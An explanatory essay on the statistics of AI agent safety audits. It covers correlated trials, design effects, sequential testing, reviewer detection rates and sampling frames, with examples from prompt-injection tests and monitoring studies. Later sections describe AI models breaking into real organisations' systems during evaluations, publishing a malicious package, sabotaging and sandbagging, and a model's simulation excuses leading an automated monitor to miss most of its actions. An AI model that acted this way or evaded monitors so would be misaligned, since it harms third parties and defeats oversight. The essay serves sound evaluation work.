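The hypothetical vendor's bound of one unsafe session in a thousand depends on its 3,000 sessions being independent, and they probably aren't. The ten sessions from each customer share a folder structure, a set of permissions and a few recurring kinds of request. If the agent handles that setup safely nine times, it will probably do so a tenth time, so reading the tenth session adds little evidence, and less than reading a session from a new customer would.

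The same problem arises when testers run one scenario repeatedly, or when one tester makes a series of attempts. In Kaur's example, an expert sends a model a hundred probes, adapting each one to the previous reply. The probes count as one trial because they all belong to one line of attack. Another trial would have to start again with a different tester or random seed and carry nothing over. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse these formulas in their own favour by counting such probes separately.

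### The design effect

The intra-cluster correlation, written ρ, measures how alike the outcomes within a group are. It is 0 if two sessions from one customer are no more alike than two from different customers, and 1 if all of a customer's sessions turn out the same way. For groups of *m* trials, the design effect is

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry as much information. With *m* at 10 and ρ at 0.2, the vendor's design effect is 2.8. Its 3,000 sessions have an effective sample size of about 1,070, which raises the upper bound from 0.1% to 0.28%.

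| ρ | Design effect | Effective sessions | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.08 | 1.72 | 1,744 | 0.17% |
| 0.16 | 2.44 | 1,230 | 0.24% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 1,071 | 0.28% |
| 0.74 | 7.66 | 392 | 0.76% |
| 1 | 10 | 300 | 0.99% |

The vendor can't estimate ρ from its own clean audit, because 3,000 identical outcomes contain no variation. It has to use an estimate from similar data or from less serious incidents in the same sessions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of the plans and reports that agents write, found correlations of 0.08 to 0.16 among sessions in the same code repository. That makes 0.2 a slightly cautious guess for sessions from the same customer.

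Repeated runs of an identical task are much more alike. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and measured a median correlation of 0.74. On average, a model's five runs on a problem all passed or all failed about 80% of the time. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's margin of error by only 14%. This correlation may not carry over to safety tests, because they set most models to vary their answers little and because models solve programming problems far more often than they act unsafely.

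The mistake grows as each scenario is repeated more times. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, has 225 scenarios, each run 30 times. Treating the runs as independent would count 225 cases as 6,750 and make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

Putting the effective sample size into the binomial formula gives only an approximate bound. The design effect corrects the variance of an average, but the bound for an audit with no failures depends on the probability of seeing none. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which draws each customer's error rate from a beta distribution (a flexible curve over rates from 0 to 1). In this model, ρ sets how widely the rates differ. With ρ at 0.2, the vendor's bound is 0.19%, so the approximation is too pessimistic here.

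The beta-binomial figure still depends on how customers differ. If only a few customers have a fault and it affects a fifth of their sessions, ρ is again about 0.2, but the bound is 0.22%. A vendor that knows the correlation but not how the fault is spread across customers can safely use 0.28%, because no pattern with that correlation gives an appreciably higher bound.

### 720 attempts or 72 scenarios

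The prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs had 72 scenarios, and the testers ran each ten times per model. An attack succeeded if it led to an irreversible harmful action, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that no attempt succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

The earlier upper bound of 0.42% treats a model's 720 attempts as independent. It applies only to the average success rate of these 72 attacks if all were tried equally often. Ten runs of one scenario without a success are still compatible with a success rate of up to 26% for that attack, and an attacker would choose the most promising attack instead of an average one.

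If each scenario counts as one trial, the upper bound is 4.1%. At 95% confidence, fewer than about one in 24 new scenarios of the same kind would produce a success within ten tries. This holds only if the 72 scenarios tested are a fair sample of that kind.

NIST, the US standards institute, separates the same two quantities in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026). According to a summary by the news site ExecutiveGov, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy is an estimate for the broader population of similar questions. One pooled margin of error can be wrong for both. In Zhou and colleagues' data, it was about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set.

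Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 shows how strongly successful attacks can cluster. In a browser test with ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios, 3.70% of attempts succeeded when the model had no additional safeguards. All the successes fell in 11 scenarios, whereas independent attempts would have produced at least one success in about 40. This implies a ρ of roughly 0.35 or more. If the Trajectory Labs attempts were equally correlated, all 720 would count as about 170 independent ones, and the bound would be about 1.7%.

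No attack in the browser test succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode on. If each scenario counts as one trial, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3%. In a separate test of computer use, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts on the unguarded model succeeded, and all the successes were in one of the 14 scenarios.

The numerator and denominator also have to be counts of the same unit. Kaur gives the example of an older Anthropic disclosure, for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that produce at least one such response (95% interval, 0.33% to 3.09%), but they can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, because the disclosure doesn't give that count. Users would want the share of responses, since responses are what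 they receive.

The Trajectory Labs zero is also weak evidence about what auto mode adds. Without auto mode, the latest Claude models had an average attack success rate of 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it means about two successes in 2,160 attempts. A model with that rate would have no failures in 720 independent attempts about half the time, even without auto mode.

The same attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with Auto-review, in 42 of 720 trials (5.83%). But those 42 successes could come from as few as five scenarios, which would make them a much weaker basis for comparing the products than 42 independent successes.

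Anthropic states several limits. Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 rather than any of the models in the results. The testers also used their own browser integration, which lacked the safeguards in the two companies' browser extensions. They tested the software versions available on July 17, and OpenAI had since released a new version of Auto-review that could change its result.

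Neither bound covers an attack designed against the finished product. Later in August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that, by Rehberger's account, works 80% of the time.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Stopping early while every session is clean does little harm, since fewer sessions give a higher bound. Continuing after a failure is harmful, and it can do much more harm than the single extension from 2,995 to 4,742 sessions described earlier.

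For example, if the vendor's agent has a true error rate of 0.1% and the staff restart their count after each unsafe session they find, they will eventually get 3,000 clean sessions in a row. This takes about 19,000 sessions on average, including 19 unsafe ones, but the vendor would announce only the last 3,000. A vendor can also go wrong without discarding any sessions. If it recalculates an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every session and continues for long enough, the interval will eventually exclude the true rate.

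The simplest remedy is to publish the number of sessions before the audit starts and keep to it. Sequential methods instead let the vendor look at the results as often as it likes. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains one family of these methods as betting against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. The vendor could bet against the hypothesis that its agent's error rate is 0.1% or higher. If that hypothesis is true, the chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20 is at most 5%, however long the game lasts. Multiplying the stake by 20 therefore supports a rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence, whenever the vendor stops.

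The vendor can choose bets that suit an agent with a true rate of 0.05%. With those bets, the stake grows by about 0.05% after every clean session and halves after every unsafe one. It reaches 20 times its original size after about 5,990 clean sessions, and each unsafe session adds about 1,390 to that number. A fixed plan needs only 2,995 sessions if all are clean. Being free to keep checking the results therefore doubles the minimum number of sessions, but it also means that one unsafe session doesn't end the audit.

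The choice of sequential method matters a great deal for rare errors. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how AI models work, uses a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. A simple version divides the 5% allowance for error among all possible sample sizes, giving size *n* the share δₙ = 6 × 0.05/(π²*n*²). The margin of error is then √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2*n*)). After 3,000 clean sessions, this formula gives an upper bound of 5.8%, which is valid but nearly useless to the vendor.

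*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) applies the betting method to systems of several agents. Its certificate doesn't assume independent trials, but it does put a condition on the average outcome of each trial given all earlier trials. The invented vendor would still do better to place one bet per customer than one per session, because after a customer has had clean sessions, a failure in that customer's later sessions is less likely, even if the average failure rate across customers is too high.

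### Runs that drop out of the count

A finding of zero unsafe errors can depend on which sessions staff leave out. The vendor's staff may have started with 3,010 sessions and excluded ten because the agent crashed, ran out of time or left an incomplete log. Those ten are not a random sample, since a session may have crashed because the agent deleted something it needed. If all ten were unsafe, the bound would rise from 0.1% to 0.56%, even before any correction for clustering.

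Scoring rules can remove failures less visibly. *ClawSafety* (2026) tests agents on 120 cases of prompt injection, runs each case three times per model and records the majority outcome. An attack that works in one run out of three therefore counts as unsuccessful. An attack that works in 5% of runs has only a 0.7% chance of counting as a success. The benchmark also counts an attack as successful only if the agent fully completes the harmful action. These rules are reasonable for comparing models, but a vendor that used them could report zero failures after seeing several.

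A vendor can prevent this by deciding beforehand which runs count, reporting every session it started and explaining each exclusion. It can then recalculate the bound, counting every excluded session as unsafe. Zhou and colleagues give this kind of account. Five of their 16,000 planned runs returned no response, all for one model on one problem, so they dropped that problem for every model and showed that this changed no pass rate by more than 0.72 percentage points. They counted runs that exceeded the time limit and answers without usable code as failures.

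### When the agent changes

An audit result can go out of date even if the underlying model stays the same. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines an agent as the combination of its prompt, tools, underlying model and the logic that coordinates them. Changing any of these produces a different agent under that definition, even if the product keeps its name.

Settings can matter as much as versions. In the coding test in the Opus 5 system card, 7.03% of attacks on the unguarded Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded when the model used extended thinking and 17.44% when it did not. The order was reversed in the browser test, where 31.5% succeeded with extended thinking and 17.8% without it. A vendor that audited one setting and shipped the other could not assume it knew whether the audit overstated or understated the risk.

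Old test cases can also miss a new version's weaknesses. NIST found that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much earlier model, resisted existing hijacking attacks significantly better than its predecessor, but new attacks developed specifically for it succeeded far more often.

A repair to auto mode also caused new failures. The company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, Anthropic strengthened the safeguard in response, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The repair was worthwhile, since the overall miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. But it would have invalidated an earlier test result with no misses if that result depended on the cases in that 2%.

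The remedy is to name the exact configuration, rerun the old cases whenever it changes, and add new ones written for the new version. This is expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-percentage-point fall in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, so one check of 50 scenarios at $5 to $15 a run costs $25,000 to $75,000. Sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments, and the method's result is "inconclusive" when there is too little evidence to pass or fail the agent. But detecting a rise in unsafe sessions from 0.05% to 0.1% would take many more runs, because that change is far smaller than ten points.

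### Small risks over long tasks

A bound from short sessions doesn't apply to longer ones. If the vendor's audited sessions averaged 40 actions and a new customer's jobs run to 400, a bound of 0.1% per session becomes about 1% per job, assuming the same risk per action. Risk also accumulates over repeated sessions. At a rate of 0.1% per session, a project of 200 independent sessions has an 18% chance of including at least one unsafe session. At the corrected bound of 0.28%, the chance is 43%.

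Clustering slows this accumulation because failures are concentrated in fewer tasks. In the Opus 5 coding test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and only 0.56% of the attempts succeeded against the unguarded model with extended thinking. Independent attempts at that rate would have broken about 27 scenarios. The attacker broke 13, which is still about a third of the 40.

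Some harms require an agent to complete several steps in order, such as obtaining credentials and then using them to reach another system. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that the risk then depends on how much progress the agent keeps after a failed attempt. Suppose there are four steps, each with a 1% chance of success per attempt, and the agent makes 100 attempts in total. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, its chance of completing the sequence is about one in a million. If it keeps its progress, the chance is about 1 in 54.

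The same clean audit can therefore support very different claims. If an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four steps, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues can certify, at 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the sequence within 169 attempts when failures erase all progress. If the agent keeps its progress, the same bound holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in real use than it was in the test, which the audit doesn't check.

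Vendors sometimes add a second agent to check the first. If each fails on 1% of tasks and their failures are independent, both fail on one task in 10,000. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested that assumption in an experiment of 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents ran on the same small model, they failed together on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. With that overlap, two agents that each fail on 1% of tasks would both fail on about 95 tasks in 10,000. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the overlap, but choosing that model from a different vendor made no significant further difference.

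## Whether the audit would have noticed an unsafe action

The people or programs that read transcripts for an audit can miss errors, as can an agent that checks another agent's work. The bounds so far depend on the vendor's staff recognising every unsafe action in the 3,000 sessions they read. If they recognise only some, the audit could find no unsafe actions even when the agent's true error rate is higher than the bound.

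### What missed errors do to the bound

An audit's detection rate, *s*, is the share of truly unsafe actions that it would recognise as unsafe. Suppose that a session is unsafe with probability *p*, and that an unsafe session contains one unsafe action. The staff then find something in a session with probability *p* × *s*. The rule of three puts an upper bound of 3/*n* on that product, so the upper bound on the true rate is

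*p* ≈ 3/(*n* × *s*)

If *n* is the vendor's effective sample size of about 1,070, a detection rate of 60% raises the bound from 0.28% to 0.47%. The last column of the table assumes a million sessions a day.

| Detection rate | Upper bound | Unsafe sessions per day at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.28% | 2,800 |
| 95% | 0.29% | 2,900 |
| 80% | 0.35% | 3,500 |
| 60% | 0.47% | 4,700 |
| 30% | 0.93% | 9,300 |
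| 13.6% | 2.1% | 21,000 |

The staff could make up for a detection rate of 60% by reading 5,000 sessions instead of 3,000, if the extra ones came from new customers. Reading every session would eliminate sampling error, but the staff could still miss unsafe sessions. If they had an independent 60% chance of catching each one, finding none would suggest that there were at most three, since they would miss all of four only 2.6% of the time. In practice, readers tend to miss whole kinds of error. Someone who thinks it normal for an agent to take full administrative rights will pass every session in which it does so, however many there are.

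### Planting known cases

A vendor can measure how often its staff detect unsafe actions by planting known ones among the sessions and counting how many the staff report. The staff must not know which sessions contain the planted actions. If they report all 60 of 60, the vendor can conclude with 95% confidence that they detect at least 95% of such actions, because staff who detect exactly 95% would find all 60 only 4.6% of the time. If they miss one, the lower bound falls to 92%.

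If the auditors find 36 of the 60 seeded cases, the estimated detection rate is 60%, but the true rate could be as low as 49%, which raises the bound on unsafe sessions to nearly 0.6%. That bound combines two limits, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, so it holds at 90% confidence rather than 95%. At ten minutes a session, reading the seeded cases takes ten hours, compared with 500 for the audit itself.

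The result applies only to unsafe actions like the seeded ones, and realistic examples are hard to make. METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assembled 10,919 transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks so that people could test automated monitors on known cases. In 1,505 runs, METR had told the model to misbehave, for example by sabotaging its task. The models often wrote in their reasoning that the user had asked for this, so METR had another AI model edit those remarks out. METR warns that these cases are often obvious, that an agent might misbehave more subtly, and that some deliberate underperformance probably leaves no sign in a transcript.

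The collection also includes misbehaviour that nobody had asked for, such as 103 runs in which a model got around the rules of its task. METR found these runs through keyword searches, suspicious scores and automated classification, and people then checked them. They are more realistic, but they over-represent misbehaviour that such searches can find, so a monitor tested on them may look better than it is. METR labelled a further 8,229 runs harmless only because it had detected no misbehaviour in them, and nobody had read them closely. It expects about 6% of those labels, or around 490, to be wrong.

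A tester can also check an audit by planting a whole model that is known to be unsafe. Anthropic ran its pre-release audit on three models that it had deliberately turned into saboteurs. The automated auditor exposed one on its own. The other two were found only because a person read some of the transcripts that had scored highest for worrying behaviour. Three models are too few to estimate how often the automated auditor would expose a saboteur, since one out of three is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. But they show that a fully automated version of this audit could have passed a saboteur.

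### How well people notice

Human reviewers can do much worse than 60%. The 1,053 paid testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts stopped 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, while the company's classifier stopped 89%. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic reports that they stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

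These rates are for live approval, which is a different task from auditing. A tester wants to get on with a coding task, sees one command before it runs and has to decide immediately. Claude Code users approve 97% of these approval prompts. The testers also worked in a test environment, so a wrong approval could not damage their own code. An auditor reads finished sessions to find unsafe actions, sees what each command led to and can go back to earlier steps. The vendor's staff should therefore do better than 13.6%, though the study can't show by how much.

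Fading attention is more likely to carry over to an audit, because the vendor's staff have about 120,000 actions to read, nearly all of them harmless. If the vendor spreads its seeded cases over the whole reading period, it can check whether the staff catch fewer in the last week than in the first.

Anthropic's counts also show that a second check can add little. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, testers stopped 6 that the classifier had allowed, and 110 of the 1,053 commands got past both. Adding human review to the classifier would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers stopped 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of the ones it blocked, so the two checks' misses were not independent. A vendor that has two people read every session can't assume that their misses are independent either.

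### AI models as readers

Reading transcripts is slow, so companies increasingly have AI models do it. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, as auditors on METR's labelled transcripts. At a 5% false-alarm rate, meaning that an auditor wrongly flags one harmless transcript in 20, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating to get a good score on a task) and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberately doing a task badly). METR's tests a year earlier had found detection rates of 80% to 90% at the same false-alarm rate. METR also found that monitors needed to see the model's written reasoning to detect sandbagging, whereas reward hacking usually shows up in the code.

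Catching more of the misbehaviour means accepting more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Such estimates stop being useful when the rate is close to zero. Suppose that one in a thousand of the vendor's 3,000 sessions is unsafe, and that an AI reader with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate checks them all. It would flag about 150 harmless sessions and two or three unsafe ones. The number of false alarms varies by about a dozen by chance, so the total would look the same if the agent were perfectly safe.

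People therefore have to read what the AI model flags. That would take the vendor's staff about 25 hours instead of 500, but only about one flag in 60 would be real, and the staff could dismiss it as a false alarm. If they recognise 90% of the real flags, the detection rate of the whole process falls from 80% to 72%. Anthropic has described the same problem in a different kind of review, where human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags that automated monitors had raised about flawed training environments, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

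An AI reader can also refuse to label the logs, as Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did when Hall and Thompson gave them METR's original prompt. They left these models out, but if a vendor's software recorded each refusal as "nothing found", the vendor would be counting unread sessions as clean.

Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that judges who read one transcript at a time miss failures that only become visible across several. For example, if the vendor's agent sent one customer record to the same outside address in each of ten sessions, a reader who saw only one of those sessions might take the message for ordinary correspondence.

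### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity evaluations two days later. Until then, it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the evaluations had finished.

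Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. All three occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

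In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and extracted credentials and user data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. The earliest of these incidents happened in April. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

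The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, later complained in a letter that Anthropic had not fully answered whether these three incidents were the only ones, or what period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered.

Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, while assembling transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. It was in a set of runs with internet access that the company's own search had missed. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent for that search because there were many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. In this run, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this. The model then broke into an outside organisation's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information.

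The July search never covered the January transcript, so nobody had misjudged it. The effect on the final count is the same as if someone had read it and missed the break-in. The search found three of the four incidents now known, or 75%, and a smaller share of the total if others remain undiscovered.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training records and many evaluations outside cybersecurity. According to its September 2026 account, a first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again, and Anthropic reports no other case of similar or worse severity.

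This is much stronger evidence than the July search, because it covers over 3,000 times as many transcripts and includes a test on known cases. But finding all four known incidents supports a detection rate of only 47% or more. If there were four more incidents, a scan with a 47% detection rate would miss them all about 8% of the time. The known incidents were also easier to find than blind seeded cases, since Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it ran the scan. The first stage could pass on only transcripts with signs of internet access, so the result provides little evidence about harm done entirely inside a closed system. Finding "no other case of similar or worse severity" also doesn't rule out milder ones.

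### When the reviewer believes the agent

Anthropic also had to revise its explanation of the incidents. In July it said they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had been told it was in a simulation and appeared to believe it. At the end of August it added that the models had engaged in motivated reasoning and had been willing to do harm to finish a task. In September it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

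Experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript prompted much of this change. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised about 1% as real in its reasoning. When researchers edited the transcript to make the real internet more obvious, the model noted more often that its target might be real, but its actions changed little. It abandoned its original route for uploading the package only when given an explicit message that the host was live on the public internet.

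The July report presented the research model's decision to stop as somewhat reassuring. When Anthropic reran the model from the same point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time.

The models' explanations also misled an automated monitor. Anthropic tested the system it uses to review transcripts after the fact, which combines a Claude Opus 4.8 monitor with a second filter. The system flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it classified the activity as allowed based on the model's claims to be in a simulation. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning would not always help. In the research model's incident, the actions alone raised no flag, and the monitor reacted only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it.

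METR had a similar problem when it used AI models to analyse the Hugging Face attack. Hall and Thompson quote its finding that GPT-5.6 Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reviewing. A vendor's seeded cases should therefore include some in which the agent gives a plausible excuse for what it does.

A single detection rate may not describe Anthropic's auto mode classifier well. It stopped 89% of the commands in the tester study, but in this investigation it would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that the third attack looked unusually like a normal capture-the-flag exercise, which the classifier has instructions not to block. Anthropic is cautious about many of the investigation's percentages because AI models did much of the grading and its staff could not check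 every label. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates.

### A vendor that published its misses

Slingshot AI makes Ash, a chatbot for mental-health support. Ash is not an agent in the sense used here, but its audit is a useful example because the company published both the failures it found and an estimate of how many it might have missed. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 20,000 conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December. They looked for cases where a user showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm but received no crisis resources, such as a helpline number.

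An AI judge read each conversation four times and flagged 800 in all. Ash's safety classifier had already flagged 456 of these. Psychologists read the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. The chatbot had given crisis resources in 77 of those. The other three, all concerning self-harm, were failures, so an audit limited to suicide risk could have reported none.

The published failure rate of 0.38% is three failures out of all 800 flagged conversations. But the psychologists found no risk in 264 of those, so there was nothing for Ash to miss. Excluding them raises the rate to 0.56%. Among the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier had overlooked, where safety depended entirely on Ash, the rate is 3.75%.

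To check for risks the AI judge had missed, clinicians read 600 conversations drawn at random from the 20,000, without seeing the judge's or the classifier's verdicts. Six contained a risk. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had provided crisis resources in each. Stamatis and colleagues report a 100% detection rate for the judge, with a 95% interval whose lower bound is 54.1%. They also report an upper bound of 0.50% on the share of conversations with an unanswered risk.

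That bound is correct, but it covers all users, and 99% of the sampled conversations contained no risk. For a user in danger, the relevant figure is the share of risky conversations that go unanswered. Six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. The larger audit suggests the real rate is far lower, but it relies on the judge to find the cases.

The researchers also corrected their count for failures the judge may have missed. Dividing three failures by a detection rate of 54.1% gives about 5.5 failures among the 20,000 conversations. This allows for uncertainty about the judge's detection rate but not for chance in how many failures it caught. At that rate, the judge could plausibly have found only three failures even if there were as many as 11. Ash had also handled the six test cases well. A remark about self-harm that is too indirect for Ash to recognize may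 also be too indirect for an AI judge, so the judge's detection rate for Ash's failures could be lower.

In September, the psychologists reviewed every conversation that the judge had flagged in at least one of its four readings and the classifier had missed. False alarms made this more work than they could sustain, so for December the researchers required three flags. The September data gives some reassurance about the change, since all three failures had at least three flags and none were among the 318 conversations with only one or two.

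Four of the six authors, including the lead author, work for Slingshot AI. The other two are at Northwestern University and New York University, and the company helped fund the New York University author's research. The paper states that its funders had no role in the analysis or the decision to publish, which is hard to reconcile with four of its authors being company employees. The study is still an internal audit, but a reader can recalculate its rates because it gives the counts at each stage. It also names groups it could not cover, including users who had not agreed to share their data.

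### Actions that left no record

Even a perfect review of the logs will miss an action that was never logged. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with its models to give feedback. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so none of this traffic was reviewed.

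A search of the filter's logs for those eleven months would have found no dangerous exchanges on these platforms, even if there had been many. Anthropic could investigate later only because the raw transcripts still existed. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors and staff had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate attack exercises, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the exercise transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

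This is good evidence that the gap did little damage, but it depends on how well Sonnet 5 detects dangerous requests, since the staff read only what it had flagged. Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind that it didn't know about were now more likely. It also raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", because the earlier assessment had not considered these platforms.

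An agent's log can have smaller gaps of the same kind. Suppose the vendor's software records each command the agent runs, but not what happens inside a script the agent wrote. If the script deletes customer files, the staff may see only that the agent ran a clean-up script. If a fifth of unsafe actions leave no trace in the log, the vendor's bound rises again, from 0.47% to 0.58%. The vendor can't measure this loss by adding seeded cases to finished logs, because the loss occurs when the log is recorded. It would have to have a test agent delete a dummy customer's files through such a script, then check whether the deletion appears in the logs the staff read.

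## Whether the audited cases resemble real use

The vendor's bound of 0.58% holds only for sessions like the 3,000 that its staff read. They drew those sessions from a list, known as the sampling frame, and a session missing from the list could not be audited. Suppose the list includes every session that a person started but omits the jobs that customers schedule to run overnight. If those jobs make up 20% of the agent's work, the audit sets no bound on the rate of unsafe errors in the 200,000 jobs that run each night. All of them could be unsafe, which would make the overall rate as high as 20.5% even with a clean audit.

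Nobody would expect every overnight job to go wrong, but that expectation comes from other knowledge about the agent. The vendor would have to state and defend that knowledge before publishing one figure for all the agent's sessions.

### What can link an audit to real use

Kaur proves that a clean result on one mix of cases sets no upper bound on the rate of harm in another mix, unless some further assumption connects the two. The proof uses an extreme case in which a harm occurs only in one kind of session, which is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all of real use. The test will almost always find no harm, even though nearly every real session causes it.

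One such assumption limits how much the mix of sessions differs between the audit and real use. Sessions are sorted into kinds, and each kind is assumed to be equally risky in both. If no kind is more than *w* times as common in real use as in the audit, the real rate is at most *w* times the audited rate. For example, if bulk changes to customer data were 1% of the audited sessions and have since grown to 5% of real ones, *w* is 5 and the vendor's bound rises from 0.58% to 2.9%. For the overnight jobs, *w* is infinite because the audit contained none.

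The vendor could instead assume that overnight jobs are at most ten times as risky as other sessions. That would give an overall bound of 1.6%, but the vendor has no data to support that figure of ten. It would do better to read some of the jobs. Reading 300, each from a different customer, would take 50 hours. If all 300 looked clean, and the staff and the logs missed as much as before, the bound for overnight jobs would be 2.1%. The overall bound would fall from 20.5% to 0.9%, at 90% confidence.

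Even a complete list can produce a distorted sample. The staff took ten sessions from each of 300 customers, so a customer that runs half of all sessions supplied no more than one that runs a few a day. Ten clean sessions leave an upper bound of 26% on that large customer's error rate, even if the staff catch every error. Privacy rules can also exclude whole groups of customers. Anthropic's comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions used only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis. Businesses with confidential records are probably less likely to agree, and an agent can do more damage at those businesses.

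Public tests can resemble ordinary use less than any of these samples do. Kaur compared the prompts in two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries that people had sent to chatbots, measuring similarity both in shared words and in meaning. Prompts within the benchmarks scored 0.18 and 0.19 for similarity to each other, but only 0.057 and 0.055 for similarity to the real queries. The two benchmarks also differed from each other about as much as they differed from real use, so agreement between them doesn't show that either is representative.

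This comparison shows less than it may seem to. Most of the real queries were ordinary, and a set of harmful requests is supposed to look different from ordinary queries. Kaur points out that the benchmarks could still resemble what real attackers send, but knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle the question. The real queries were also sent to chatbots, so the comparison doesn't cover the long working sessions in which agents act.

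### Two miss rates for one safeguard

The fullest published comparison of a vendor's safety figure with an outside test is for Claude Code's auto mode. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the safeguard missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted while trying to help. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's staff. A month later, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a miss rate of 81%.

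Auto mode allows read-only actions and edits to files inside the agent's project without review. It sends everything else, including commands, to a classifier, which first applies a fast yes-or-no filter and then reasons more slowly about any action the filter flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools, so neither the agent nor a hostile web page can influence its decision with arguments.

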